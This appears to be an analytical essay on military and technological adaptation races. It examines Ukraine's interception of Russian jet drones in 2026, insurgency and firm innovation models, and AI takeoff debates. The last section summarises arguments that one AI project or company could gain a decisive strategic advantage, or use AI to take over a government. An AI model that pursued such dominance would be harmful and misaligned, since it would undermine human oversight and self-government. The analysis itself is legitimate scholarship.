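Russia responded with faster drones. A Ukrainian military intelligence study published on 25 May 2026 concluded that Russia had introduced the new jet-powered Geran-4 "as a countermeasure against the effectiveness of our interceptor" systems (quoted in DroneXL, 2026). Jet drones fly at around 400 kilometres an hour, which leaves defenders less time to detect and reach them. Expensive air-defence missiles can still stop them, since they already stop cruise missiles. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* explains that interceptor drones struggle because Ukraine designed them to catch slow targets.

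Russia used only 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026). Harasym and colleagues count about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Russia’s New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop*, put August at roughly 2,800. They report that Ukraine had been stopping more than nine in ten propeller-driven Shaheds but only about six in ten of the jets, so a jet was about four times as likely to get through.

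In September Vladimir Putin claimed that Kyiv had no "antidote" to Russia's new jet-powered drones and wanted an air ceasefire out of weakness. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) reported that Ukraine had already shown it could shoot them down, but that doing so at scale could cost billions. The jet-powered drones also cost Russia more than the earlier Gerans, which had appealed mainly because they were cheap.

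Ukraine's results then improved. Muchitsch gives interception rates of 50 to 60 percent for the summer, 66 percent for October and 77.4 percent for the week of 22 to 28 November. Of the 1,126 jets launched that November week, 255 escaped. He calculates that 450 to 563 would have escaped at the summer's rates. The 66 percent figure comes from the General Staff's October statement, which also gives a rate of 89 percent for conventional Shaheds.

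The rates alone overstate the recovery, because Russia was also launching more jets. The table gives both, with the number Ukraine failed to stop converted to a weekly average.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Not stopped, per week | Source of the launches and rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,500 | 50–60% | about 135–170 | Harasym and colleagues; Muchitsch |
| August | about 2,800 | about 60% | about 250 | Smart and Pfarrer |
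| September | 2,730 | about 55% | about 290 | President Zelensky |
| October | about 4,000 | 66% | about 310 | Estimate from Armed Forces of Ukraine totals |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77.4% | 255 | Muchitsch |
| 28 November–4 December | at least 1,170 | about 77% | about 270 | Estimate from Ukrinform's totals |

Ukraine stopped a much larger share of the jets in late November than in August, but about as many got through each week. Its engineers and pilots had roughly kept pace with Russia's factories. Some of the drones Ukraine didn't stop will have crashed or missed, so the last figures are not counts of hits.

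The October estimate is calculated from the General Staff's figures. The General Staff reported 6,473 conventional and jet-powered Shaheds launched and 4,859 destroyed, and its interception rates for the two types fit those totals only if about 60 percent of the drones were jets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jets intercepted, which gives almost the same share.

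Sources disagree on how many Russian jet-powered drones Ukraine intercepted in September. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) repeats Volodymyr Zelensky's statement that Ukraine intercepted about 55 percent of 2,730, or roughly 1,500. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 1,935, which would be 71 percent. If the ministry's count is right, Ukraine did slightly worse in October than in September, and its improvement was less steady than the usual sequence of percentages suggests. Either way, the interception rate in late November was well above the summer rate.

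Rates also vary widely between attacks. On 30 September Ukraine shot down or jammed 84 percent of the jet drones in a daytime raid, 146 of them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*. Zelensky's figure for the whole month was little more than half. A single good week in November could therefore have been luck, but the following week was about as good, and on 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent or better.

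All these figures come from Ukraine, and no outside body counts every drone. Ukrainian officials have reason to reassure the public and show donors that their help works, but they are also asking for more missiles, so they have reason not to make the problem look solved. Drapatyi called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation".

Russia's advantage in the summer was temporary, but it did lasting harm. Fenbert reports that 2026 is the deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022, and that the civilian death toll in October was 95 percent higher than a year earlier. He blames ballistic missiles as well as jets. Smart and Pfarrer argue that the jets nevertheless neither won Russia territory nor forced Ukraine to surrender.

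Muchitsch concludes that Russian investment in a new weapon may bring diminishing returns by the time mass production begins. Russia has already moved on to other weapons, including relatively cheap cruise missiles. Ukraine intercepted 86 of one type, the Banderol, in September and 143 in October. Muchitsch also mentions the Filin, which Russia began using towards the end of summer. These missiles began to arrive before Ukraine had finished dealing with the jets.

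### Was the jet drone a quick answer?

Tollast argues that Russia's jet drones came from a military-industrial strategy lasting years, although their timing makes them look like a fast reaction to the interceptors. He says that speed of this kind depends on engineering capability that a country has to build up in advance. Meanwhile, much of Ukraine's innovation in air defence had gone into improving cheap interceptors, which are very unlikely to catch a jet.

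Analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms warned in early 2025 that Russia was about to jump several iteration cycles ahead, but nobody with enough authority acted. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. The warning came more than a year before the jets arrived in large numbers, so a better forecast might have helped more than a shorter adaptation cycle.

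Tollast's account is consistent with the intelligence service's description of the Geran-4 as a countermeasure. Russia could have spent years learning to build jet drones, then decided to mass-produce them because the interceptors were working. In that case, Russia responded quickly because it had already done most of the work, much as its jammers were already in place when American guided bombs arrived in 2023. Ukraine also has long-running projects, such as the Bars, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile that it designed in 2024 and was mass-producing by April 2026.

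*The Military Technological Arms Race in Ukraine*, a podcast from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute, describes each innovation as giving a shorter advantage than the one before. The long-range drones offer some support for this. The Shahed was in use for more than two and a half years before an interceptor first brought one down, the interceptors worked at scale for perhaps four months before the jets arrived in large numbers, and the jets lost some of their advantage within about five months. But these are only three cases, and they do not measure the same thing. The first period ends with a single interception, and the third ends with the jets only partly countered. If advantages are getting shorter, each one leaves less time to build on it, which makes compounding harder.

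### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile falls on its target at several times the speed of sound, so only a few expensive air-defence systems, such as the American Patriot, can stop one. By one tally, Ukraine had intercepted 227 of 939 Russian Iskander and Kinzhal missiles, or 24 percent, up to October 2025, with most of the interceptions in a few attacks. Russia already had both missiles before the invasion.

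A year later, Ukraine still lacked an adequate defence against ballistic missiles. In its October 2026 statement, the General Staff called them a significant challenge and asked for better means of stopping them. The defence ministry counted 8 interceptions of the Iskander-M and its North Korean counterpart, the KN-23, in September and 11 in October, but did not say how many Russia had launched, so these figures don't show whether the interception rate was rising or falling. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine intercepts most slow drones, while the ministry is asking allies to fill the gap in ballistic missile defence.

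The most important difference from the drones is that Ukraine cannot make the countermeasure itself. A Ukrainian workshop can build an interceptor drone, test it, and change it if it performs badly, but it cannot build a Patriot missile. Ukraine can tell its allies what it needs, but they decide how many missiles to make and send, so it controls very little of the adaptation cycle. Ukraine was in a similar position with the Excalibur shell, which it did not design and could not fix.

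Defenders also get far less practice against ballistic missiles than against drones. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026 alone, Russia launched more jet drones than the 939 ballistic missiles in the whole tally. Drone crews can try something and have a decent idea within days of whether it worked. A Patriot crew may wait weeks for its next target, and no commander wants to spend scarce missiles on an experiment.

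Interceptions were concentrated in a few attacks, which suggests that the defence can work where Ukraine has enough launchers and missiles. If so, much of the gap comes from a shortage of equipment, which faster redesign would not fix. Such a shortage can last for years, until someone builds and delivers more.

Russia's lead in ballistic missiles has lasted, but there is no good evidence that it has compounded. To compound, Russia's success with these missiles would have to help it improve later ones or speed up its development. Strikes on power stations and factories might have a similar effect by slowing Ukrainian production, but nobody has published figures that separate this effect from the damage drones do. The case does show that a countermeasure doesn't always arrive within months, even when the defender knows exactly what it needs.

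### Has Ukraine outpaced Russia?

In March 2025 Chatham House argued that Ukraine's advantage was its "ability to regularly outpace Russia in the innovation cycle", and described Russia's defence industry as more centralised and bureaucratic, and slower to adapt. It gave no timings for either side. If the claim was right and speed was decisive, Ukraine should have done better over the following year.

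Ukraine mostly did worse. Russia gained ground throughout 2025, Ukraine's interception rate fell, and Russia improved its drone units by learning from Ukraine's. Ukraine recovered in early 2026, but the recovery was partly over by July. Chatham House may still have been right that Ukraine was quicker, because a slower side with more factories and soldiers can win ground anyway. But the outcomes don't support the idea that Ukraine's speed was producing a growing advantage.

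Other researchers dispute that Russia was slow. According to CSIS, Russia developed the Geran quickly, acting on constant reports from the front while several factories worked on rival designs. Another CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), finds that Russian ideas often begin with civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level, and that the state expands production after a design has proved itself in battle. This is much closer to the Ukrainian system than Chatham House's description suggests.

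Judgements about who adapts faster have also tended to follow recent battlefield success. New Kontinent's *Early in the War, Moscow Struggled to Shift Gears*, an essay from early 2024, gave Ukraine the early advantage in adaptation but judged that Moscow was by then "outlearning Kyiv". Chatham House put Ukraine ahead a year later. By October 2026 Harasym and colleagues had Russia one step ahead. The lead may have changed each time, but if observers judge speed by recent success, their verdicts cannot serve as evidence that speed causes success. An independent test would need cycle times for both armies, measured before anyone knew the result.

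Ukraine was probably faster than Russia at adapting small drones at the front, where its programmers and manufacturers worked closely with the crews. The case that it was faster is much weaker for long-range weapons, where Russia chose the type of attack and Ukraine had to respond. Chatham House's own article describes technological advantages in war as temporary, which is hard to reconcile with a lead that grows by itself.

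### What else moved the lead

Ukraine and Russia differ in more than how fast they adapt. Ukraine cannot match Russia's manpower or conventional arms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, so a Ukrainian lead in drones might show up as ground it didn't lose. Manpower also affects air defence, and Tollast describes a race in 2025 to find enough people to crew the interceptor teams.

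Ukraine's lead in adaptation might still have been compounding all along, while Russia's growing numbers of drones and soldiers offset its effect. The war would then look like a stalemate even though Ukraine was improving faster and faster.

The summer of 2026 counts against this. In mid-May, Russia sent 2,500 drones in a week, and Ukraine shot down a high share of them. In June, Russia sent only about 350 jet-powered drones in the whole month, but the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen. Ukraine's defences coped with many familiar drones and did badly against far fewer new ones, so the change of weapon must have mattered more than the number launched. Production became more important later, when Russia launched so many jet-powered drones that Ukraine's improved interception rate brought little relief.

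Donated aircraft may account for a large part of the recovery that followed, with new Ukrainian interceptors contributing less than the headline rate suggests. Drapatyi credits Ukraine's F-16s, American-designed fighters donated by European countries, with 40 percent of all jet drones brought down, and he reported problems with the supply of their missiles. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that restrictions on American satellite services in October exposed Kyiv's dependence on them. A decision in Washington can therefore change the interception rate even if neither army adapts faster.

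Russia also depends on other countries. The Shahed was an Iranian design, and Harasym and colleagues report that a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of raw material to make carbon fibre for drone bodies. Ukraine relied on Chinese components for nearly all its drones in the first year of the war, but by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This makes Ukraine's drone production less vulnerable to decisions by the Chinese government, and it took several years of work that no measure of cycle time would capture.

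Geography and weather affect which weapons matter most. Russia can choose which city to attack, while Ukraine has to spread its defences over a large country, and cities near the border get very little warning of a missile. Drapatyi put the interception rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 percent, depending on the weather, and interceptor drones do less well in bad weather. Some of the difference between a week in July and a week in November may be due to the weather.

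In four years of changing leads, neither side has yet found an advantage large and lasting enough to win the war. This does not show that a decisive advantage is impossible, so Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) goes too far when it argues that drones have made decisive victory impossible and that such wars inevitably end in stalemate. Russia's jets came when Ukraine still had fighters, missiles and working factories to fall back on. The same number of jets might have done far more damage in 2022.

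## When does faster iteration widen a gap, and when does it only hold one open?

An army can adapt faster than its enemy for years without getting further ahead. Whether its lead grows depends on whether its improvements keep working once they reach the front, or the enemy copies or counters them. Three races with invented numbers show how much this matters.

### Three invented races

In the first race, each adaptation cycle makes a side's weapons 5 percent more effective, and neither side copies or counters the other. One side completes a cycle every 4 weeks and the other every 6. In a year the faster side completes 13 cycles and the slower side about 8.67. The difference of 4.33 cycles puts the faster side 24 percent ahead (1.05^4.33 ≈ 1.24), and after two years it is 53 percent ahead. Its lead in time also grows. The slower side needs 78 weeks to complete 13 cycles, so it is 26 weeks behind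 at the end of the first year and 52 weeks behind at the end of the second.

People who say that speed wins probably have this race in mind. The lead in speed does not compound, because the leader's cycle still takes 4 weeks in the second year. The result depends on each improvement multiplying the ones before it. If each cycle instead adds 5 percent of the original effectiveness, the faster side is 15 percent ahead after a year and 23 percent after two, and it can never get more than 50 percent ahead. When improvements do multiply, the slower side can keep level on a 6-week cycle by having better ideas, if each one raises its effectiveness by about 7.6 percent.

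If the slower side copies each of the leader's improvements 8 weeks after it appears, the leader makes two more in that time. It therefore stays two improvements ahead, or about 10 percent, however long the race lasts. Anything the slower side invents for itself narrows the gap. If the leader cuts its cycle from 4 weeks to 2, its lead grows to four improvements, or about 22 percent, and then stops growing. To keep widening the gap, the leader would have to keep getting faster, as it might if technological progress accelerated.

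The follower may not have enough engineers to copy several improvements at once. If it can manage only one 8-week project at a time, copying every version in turn will leave it further and further behind. But it can keep the gap between 10 and 16 percent by skipping versions and always copying the newest one. Real copying lags vary a good deal, but any fixed lag limits the gap in this way as long as the leader's pace is steady.

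In the third race, one side fields a new weapon every 8 weeks and the enemy needs 6 weeks to counter it. The first side then has an advantage for 6 weeks out of every 8, or 75 percent of the time. If the enemy needs only 3 weeks, the share falls to 37.5 percent. Over two years and 13 new weapons, that adds up to 78 weeks of advantage against the slower enemy and 39 against the faster one. Neither share grows with the number of rounds, because no advantage carries over from a countered weapon to the next one.

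Speed still matters a great deal in this race. If the first side fielded a new weapon every 6 weeks instead of every 8, it would always have one that the enemy could not yet counter. The casualties and damage it inflicted would add up even though its technical lead would not grow. If its attacks also delayed the enemy's next countermeasure, for instance by destroying workshops, the enemy would take longer to counter each new weapon than the last, and the lead would begin to compound.

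| Time elapsed | Gap when improvements last | Gap when the enemy copies after 8 weeks | Share of time ahead when the enemy counters after 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 10% | about 75% |
| 2 years | 53% | 10% | 75% |
| 5 years | 188% | 10% | about 75% |

The contest over Ukraine's cities looks most like the third race, because the share of drones getting through has risen and fallen within a range.

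### The Red Queen and the insurgents

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists borrowed the name for species that have to keep evolving because their enemies do. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, with the insurgents as the Red Queen and the American-led coalition as a slower "Blue King".

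They took their data from iCasualties, a public website that records coalition deaths. The records ran from 2001 to summer 2010 for Afghanistan and from 2003 to summer 2010 for Iraq. For each province they listed the fatal days, meaning days on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier, and measured the intervals between them. They then fitted a curve that researchers also use to describe how factory workers and surgical teams get faster with practice:

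nth interval = first interval × n^(−b)

The exponent b measures how quickly the intervals between fatal days shrink. If the first two fatal days in a province are 100 days apart and b is 0, later intervals stay at about 100 days. If b is 0.5, the 25th interval is 20 days, and if b is 1, it is 4 days. If b is negative, the intervals get longer, which is what the coalition wanted.

To explain the curve, Johnson and his co-authors treated the insurgents' lead as a position on a line. On each fatal day, a coin toss moves the lead one step up or down, and a bigger lead makes fatal days more frequent. After n tosses, the typical distance from the starting point is the square root of n, so the intervals between fatal days shrink in proportion to one over the square root of n, and b is 0.5. If the military never adapts, the lead grows by a full step each time and b is 1. If the military answers every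 advance almost at once, the lead and b both stay near zero. A b above 1 means the insurgents' lead grows faster and faster, which is the model's equivalent of a compounding lead.

The provinces' values were scattered around 0.5, and only a few were above 1. So even if the model is right, the insurgents' lead was compounding in very few places.

In the coin-toss version, neither side is faster or cleverer than the other, yet the typical lead grows from 10 steps after 100 tosses to 20 steps after 400. A large and widening gap can therefore come from luck alone. A b well above 0.5 would suggest a real advantage, because gains then tend to follow other gains. If gains tend to provoke setbacks, b falls below 0.5.

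Johnson and colleagues also found that provinces with a long first interval tended to escalate faster. A straight line, b = 0.91 × log₁₀(first interval in days) − 1.25, fitted the Afghan provinces closely, with an R² of 0.9. On this line, a province whose first interval is about 24 days does not escalate, while b is 0.5 for a first interval of 84 days and 1 for about 300 days. They used the line to predict later fatal days from the first interval alone, and reported that even their worst prediction had the right order of magnitude.

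Some of this regularity may come from how the curves are fitted. When a curve is fitted to scattered points, an error that makes it steeper also raises its starting value, so steep curves and long first intervals will tend to appear together even if nothing in the war connects them.

About half the provinces had too few fatal days to fit a curve. The team took this as support for the model, since the military should be ahead most of the time in about half of all coin-toss races. But a province might also have been quiet because few coalition soldiers went there. In Iraq, though, the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge, which gave insurgents more targets. The number of targets therefore cannot by itself explain how often insurgents killed someone.

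*Science* published a later version of the study in July 2011. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, it added data on suicide bombings by Hezbollah and Pakistani militants and on more than 3,000 terrorist attacks since 1968. Fatal attacks with improvised explosive devices (homemade bombs) escalated more slowly than other fatal attacks, which the team took as a sign that the coalition adapted better to these bombs than to other threats. The rate of fatal attacks stayed steady in Kabul and Zabul provinces.

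### What the curve leaves open

The fit is evidence that deadly days came closer together in many violent provinces in a fairly regular way. It is much weaker evidence about adaptation, because nobody measured it. Johnson and his co-authors inferred the insurgents' lead from the timing of attacks and then used that lead to explain the timing.

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, found a similar curve in the records of 910 terrorist organisations. Across all the groups, the delay between attacks fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number already carried out, which is a b of about 1. They explained the curve by the organisations' size. In their account, attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks in parallel. An organisation with twice as many cells attacks twice as often, although no cell plans any faster.

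Some evidence supports this explanation. Among 80 groups with expert estimates of their size, the larger ones had shorter delays between deadly attacks, though the estimates gave only each group's maximum size to the nearest order of magnitude. Larger and more experienced groups did not kill more people per attack, so there was no sign that learning made individual attacks deadlier.

Clauset and Gleditsch describe a lead that compounds through recruitment rather than faster adaptation. Most of the groups they studied never reached a high rate of attack, so the compounding usually stopped early. They call the Red Queen explanation "difficult to validate" because it does not specify how real events move the two sides in the imagined race. Russia's drone campaign is ambiguous in the same way, because a rising number of launches may reflect new factories more than better drones.

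A later study by one of the Red Queen team also weakens the case for reading b as a measure of adaptation. In *Quantitative patterns in drone wars*, Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson (2018) fitted the curve to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. The strikes sped up sharply and later slowed, so b was large and positive, then negative. The targets had no air defences and could do little to stop the strikes, so the researchers attributed the slowdown to constraints on the attacker, such as politics and funding. If b can vary this much when one side barely affects the pace, changes in b in Iraq or Afghanistan might also have had causes other than an adaptation race.

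The study's data were also narrow. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political-science blog The Monkey Cage, pointed out that the published study used about 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, while coalition records showed at least 21,000 bombs detonated or found. For Iraq, the figures were about 1,200 and 86,000. The study also left out attacks on civilians and on Afghan and Iraqi forces.

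The team had excluded non-fatal attacks because they happened almost every day, and including them would have made nearly every interval one day long. The curve therefore describes how often attacks killed a coalition soldier. Better armour, faster medical evacuation or fewer patrols could have lengthened the intervals without any change in what the insurgents could do.

### Innovation races between firms

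Economists have studied the same question about companies since the 1980s. When two firms compete through a series of innovations, the leader may pull further ahead, which economists call increasing dominance, or the laggard may catch up. If the firms keep overtaking each other, economists call it action-reaction. Their models can produce any of these outcomes, depending on the assumptions about profits, costs and the kind of innovation.

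In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) model two firms whose efforts, along with chance, change the gap between them. They find that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoff, which is their profits minus the cost of their efforts.

The leading firm has more at stake than the laggard whenever the two earn more in total with a gap between them than when they are level. In a hypothetical case, two firms earn 4 each when level, and when one is ahead it earns 9 and the other earns 1. The leader would lose 5 if the laggard caught up, while the laggard would gain only 3, so the leader has more reason to spend on research. If level firms instead earn 5 each and unequal ones earn 7 and 1, the leader would lose 2 and the laggard would gain 4, so the laggard has more reason to spend.

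Costs can also give a firm a reason to widen the gap, because getting far enough ahead can end the contest and spare both sides further effort. Budd and colleagues also found in simulations that the laggard may work harder even when every other effect favours the leader, because the firms' efforts and the direction of the race can reinforce each other.

Two armies fight over stakes that are closer to fixed, since one side's territorial gain is the other's loss. If the total barely changes, higher combined profits cannot drive increasing dominance, though other causes might. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models a race in which the total payoff and each firm's research budget are both fixed, and the firms choose only which line of research to follow. If the laggard follows the leader's line, the two succeed and fail together and the laggard never catches up.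 It therefore often gambles on a different line, even a slightly less promising one, and on average falls further behind.

This result holds only when the leader is already well ahead and the two lines of research are almost equally promising. If one line is much better, both firms choose it. Cabral also suspects that the result would change with more than two competitors, which matters for a war in which allies do some of the research.

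Size can also help a leader. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) shows that a firm with lower costs or better products usually sells more, and so gains more from the next improvement to each unit. Similarly, raising the hit rate by one percentage point gives 1,000 more hits a month to an army that flies 100,000 drones a month, but only 200 to an army that flies 20,000. This favours the army with more drones, which may be slower to redesign them.

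Athey and Schmutzler find that a leader can lose its advantage if it has used up most of the available improvements, or if the firms plan far enough ahead. The kind of innovation also matters. An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler 1999), contrasts small improvements with races for a new technology. When every firm pays the same price for the same small improvement, the leader tends to extend its lead. In a race for a new technology, the same spending may take either firm to the same new level. If the leader's product has a quality of 100, the laggard's has 80, and the new technology gives 120, the laggard gains 40 and the leader gains 20. IBM lost its early lead in mainframe computers in the 1960s and 1970s, and aircraft makers have repeatedly leapfrogged one another.

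At the other extreme, Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* describes a market in which a more inventive challenger soon displaces each leader. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) explain in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* that in many such models the leader already earns a monopolist's profits, so a new product is worth less to it than to an outsider who earns nothing. An army at war has less reason to relax, because its current weapon loses value whenever the enemy finds a countermeasure.

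In the model by Aghion and his co-authors, a lagging firm needs one innovation to draw level, however far behind it is, and another to get ahead. Firms tend to do the most research when they are level, because each wants to escape the competition. A little copying therefore usually speeds up progress across the economy by making more firms level. If copying becomes very easy, progress eventually stops because nobody profits from inventing. In war, moderate copying could make both armies' weapons improve quickly while the capability gap stayed small. Soldiers on both sides would be in more danger, as they were after Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drones.

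These models fit the first two invented races better than the third. A rival can copy a firm's cheaper production process or develop a better one, but it can't jam the firm's process. An army can lose the benefit of an improvement to jamming even when its enemy has built nothing as good.

### When speed accumulates

A faster side keeps widening its lead if its improvements last, carry over to the next design and are hard for the enemy to counter. A change of radio frequency usually doesn't meet these conditions, because the enemy can jam the new frequency too. A testing range that gives engineers results in a day instead of a week can speed up work on many designs for years, and the enemy can't cancel that benefit with a software update, although it can bomb the range.

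Improvements may stay useful for some time and still not help against a new threat. Ukraine's interceptor drones still catch propeller-driven Shaheds, but much of the work that went into them was little use against jet-powered ones. In the economists' terms, Russia had moved to a different technology after Ukraine made a series of small improvements.

The cost of a countermeasure matters because the enemy has to pay it again in every round. If a side spends $10 million on an improvement that its enemy can cancel for $1 million, innovating faster may exhaust its budget. If the costs are reversed, the enemy may know how to respond but be unable to afford it, in which case the improvement will last.

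Most improvements probably meet these conditions only in part. In the first race, the faster side was 24 percent ahead after a year because each 5 percent gain lasted in full. If countermeasures cancel four fifths of each gain on both sides, leaving 1 percent, the faster side is only about 4 percent ahead after a year and 9 percent after two. The gap still widens, but so slowly that the other side could close it with one good idea.

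The lead starts to compound when some lasting improvements shorten the leader's cycle. If better testing cuts that cycle from 4 weeks to 3 while the enemy's stays at 6, the leader makes 8.7 more improvements a year than the enemy, up from 4.3. If each improvement adds the full 5 percent, the leader would gain 53 percent on the enemy in one year, which took two years at the old pace.

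## Does faster technological progress lengthen a leader's head start?

In the hypothetical races, technology advanced at a steady pace, or one side shortened its cycle once. People who expect AI to transform research imagine the pace rising every year for everyone. A faster pace does not automatically lengthen a head start measured in months, and may shorten it, but each month of lead can represent a much larger gap in what the two sides can do.

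### The thirty-year argument

In 2019 many people who thought about AI expected a gradual takeoff, with progress spread over so many companies and countries that nobody could get far enough ahead to dominate. They often cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted Christiano's forecast in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) but argued that one project might still come to dominate. He put the chance at 30 percent or more.

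Kokotajlo began by applying chess's Elo ratings to military history. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had at least that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, he said, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning that a single new ship could beat all the old ones together. He also thought fighter pilots with planes 30 years newer than their opponents' would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition.

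If a 30-year lead was enough then, and technology now moves ten times faster, a 3-year lead should be enough. If it moves a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough. Companies often lead their rivals by that much.

Kokotajlo said he was no historian, and the comparisons favor the newer side because they match weapons against weapons. A force that could sink every warship of 1910 would not necessarily be able to govern the world of 1910. Still, it is hard to deny that 30 years of industrial progress could decide a battle.

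A common objection was that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get that far ahead. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project either publishes or hoards each innovation, and can use its own secrets plus everything public. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader hoards 100 more, and each of ten rivals hoards 50. The rivals have 500 secrets between them, but each can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. The leader also discovers things slightly faster than the second-best project, so its lead grows even though the rivals together discover far more.

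Faster progress can lengthen a leader's head start only if the leader keeps its secrets. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought that a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy, and that people would leak and spy at roughly their usual pace while research ran 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but made its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo also expected investors or governments to fund several years of secrecy, since DeepMind was being funded at the time even though it had never made a profit.

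Rivals could pool their research against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. A successful coalition would also count as one project and might gain a decisive advantage.

In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet", and leaks and sales cut the leader's head start from a year to six months. He compared those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started from, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so technological progress would have to become about three times faster to match his figure. The low end of both ranges is below the 30 years he thought decisive.

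### The mistake about time

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument of *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that he had confused the number of ideas a project hoards with the amount of time it is ahead. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

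Kokotajlo first considered projects that hoard all their ideas and make discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas they already have. If the leader has 100 ideas and the follower has 80, the leader will be 200 ahead by the time it has 1,000. But the follower always reaches each level the same amount of time after the leader. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

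If projects share most of their progress, the leader's head start shrinks in clock time. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that makes 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and gets 90 percent from public research. He compared the projects to two cars that get most of their acceleration from a strong wind pushing both equally.

Suppose two projects each gain about 100 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead. Progress then becomes ten times faster. Each year both projects gain 900 new public ideas, and the leader finds 100 of its own while the follower finds 80. After a year the leader is 120 ideas ahead instead of 100. But the follower now gains 980 ideas a year, so the leader's head start has shrunk from one year to about six weeks.

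Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a takeoff would be very hard for a project responsible for a small part of general progress, almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The problem is more serious than this exchange suggests, because when everyone speeds up together, the lead a project needs and the lead it has shrink in years by the same factor. If dominating takes a lead of 3,000 ideas, that is 30 years at 100 ideas a year and 3 years at ten times that pace. A project with 100 secret ideas has a thirtieth of what it needs at either speed.

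A leader benefits from the faster pace only if it makes a larger share of the discoveries or keeps more of them secret. Kokotajlo guessed that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

Christiano agreed with part of the original claim. Kokotajlo's review quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less and less time if progress accelerated. He doubted only that a smaller actor, such as a company, could do it. Kokotajlo replied that a company might use its technology to take over a government instead of fighting it.

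Christiano's concession matters more than his disagreement in a contest between armies, because a major power does a larger share of the relevant research than any company and can classify the results. Its lead still may not grow, since its enemy may be another major power with the same advantages.

### Growth that speeds up with size

A lead's effect can grow much larger even if its length in time stays the same. Tom Davidson makes an economic argument of this kind in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

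Economies have lately grown exponentially, doubling roughly every 30 years. If one country's output is eight times another's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output. A larger economy would grow at a faster rate, and he uses this formula for it:

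Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output and t is the time in years. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output. If k is 0.1, an economy with an output of 1 grows at 10 percent a year, and once its output reaches 2, it grows at 20 percent a year.

Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Clock-time lead |
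|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 2.5 years |
| 9.9 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 2.5 years |

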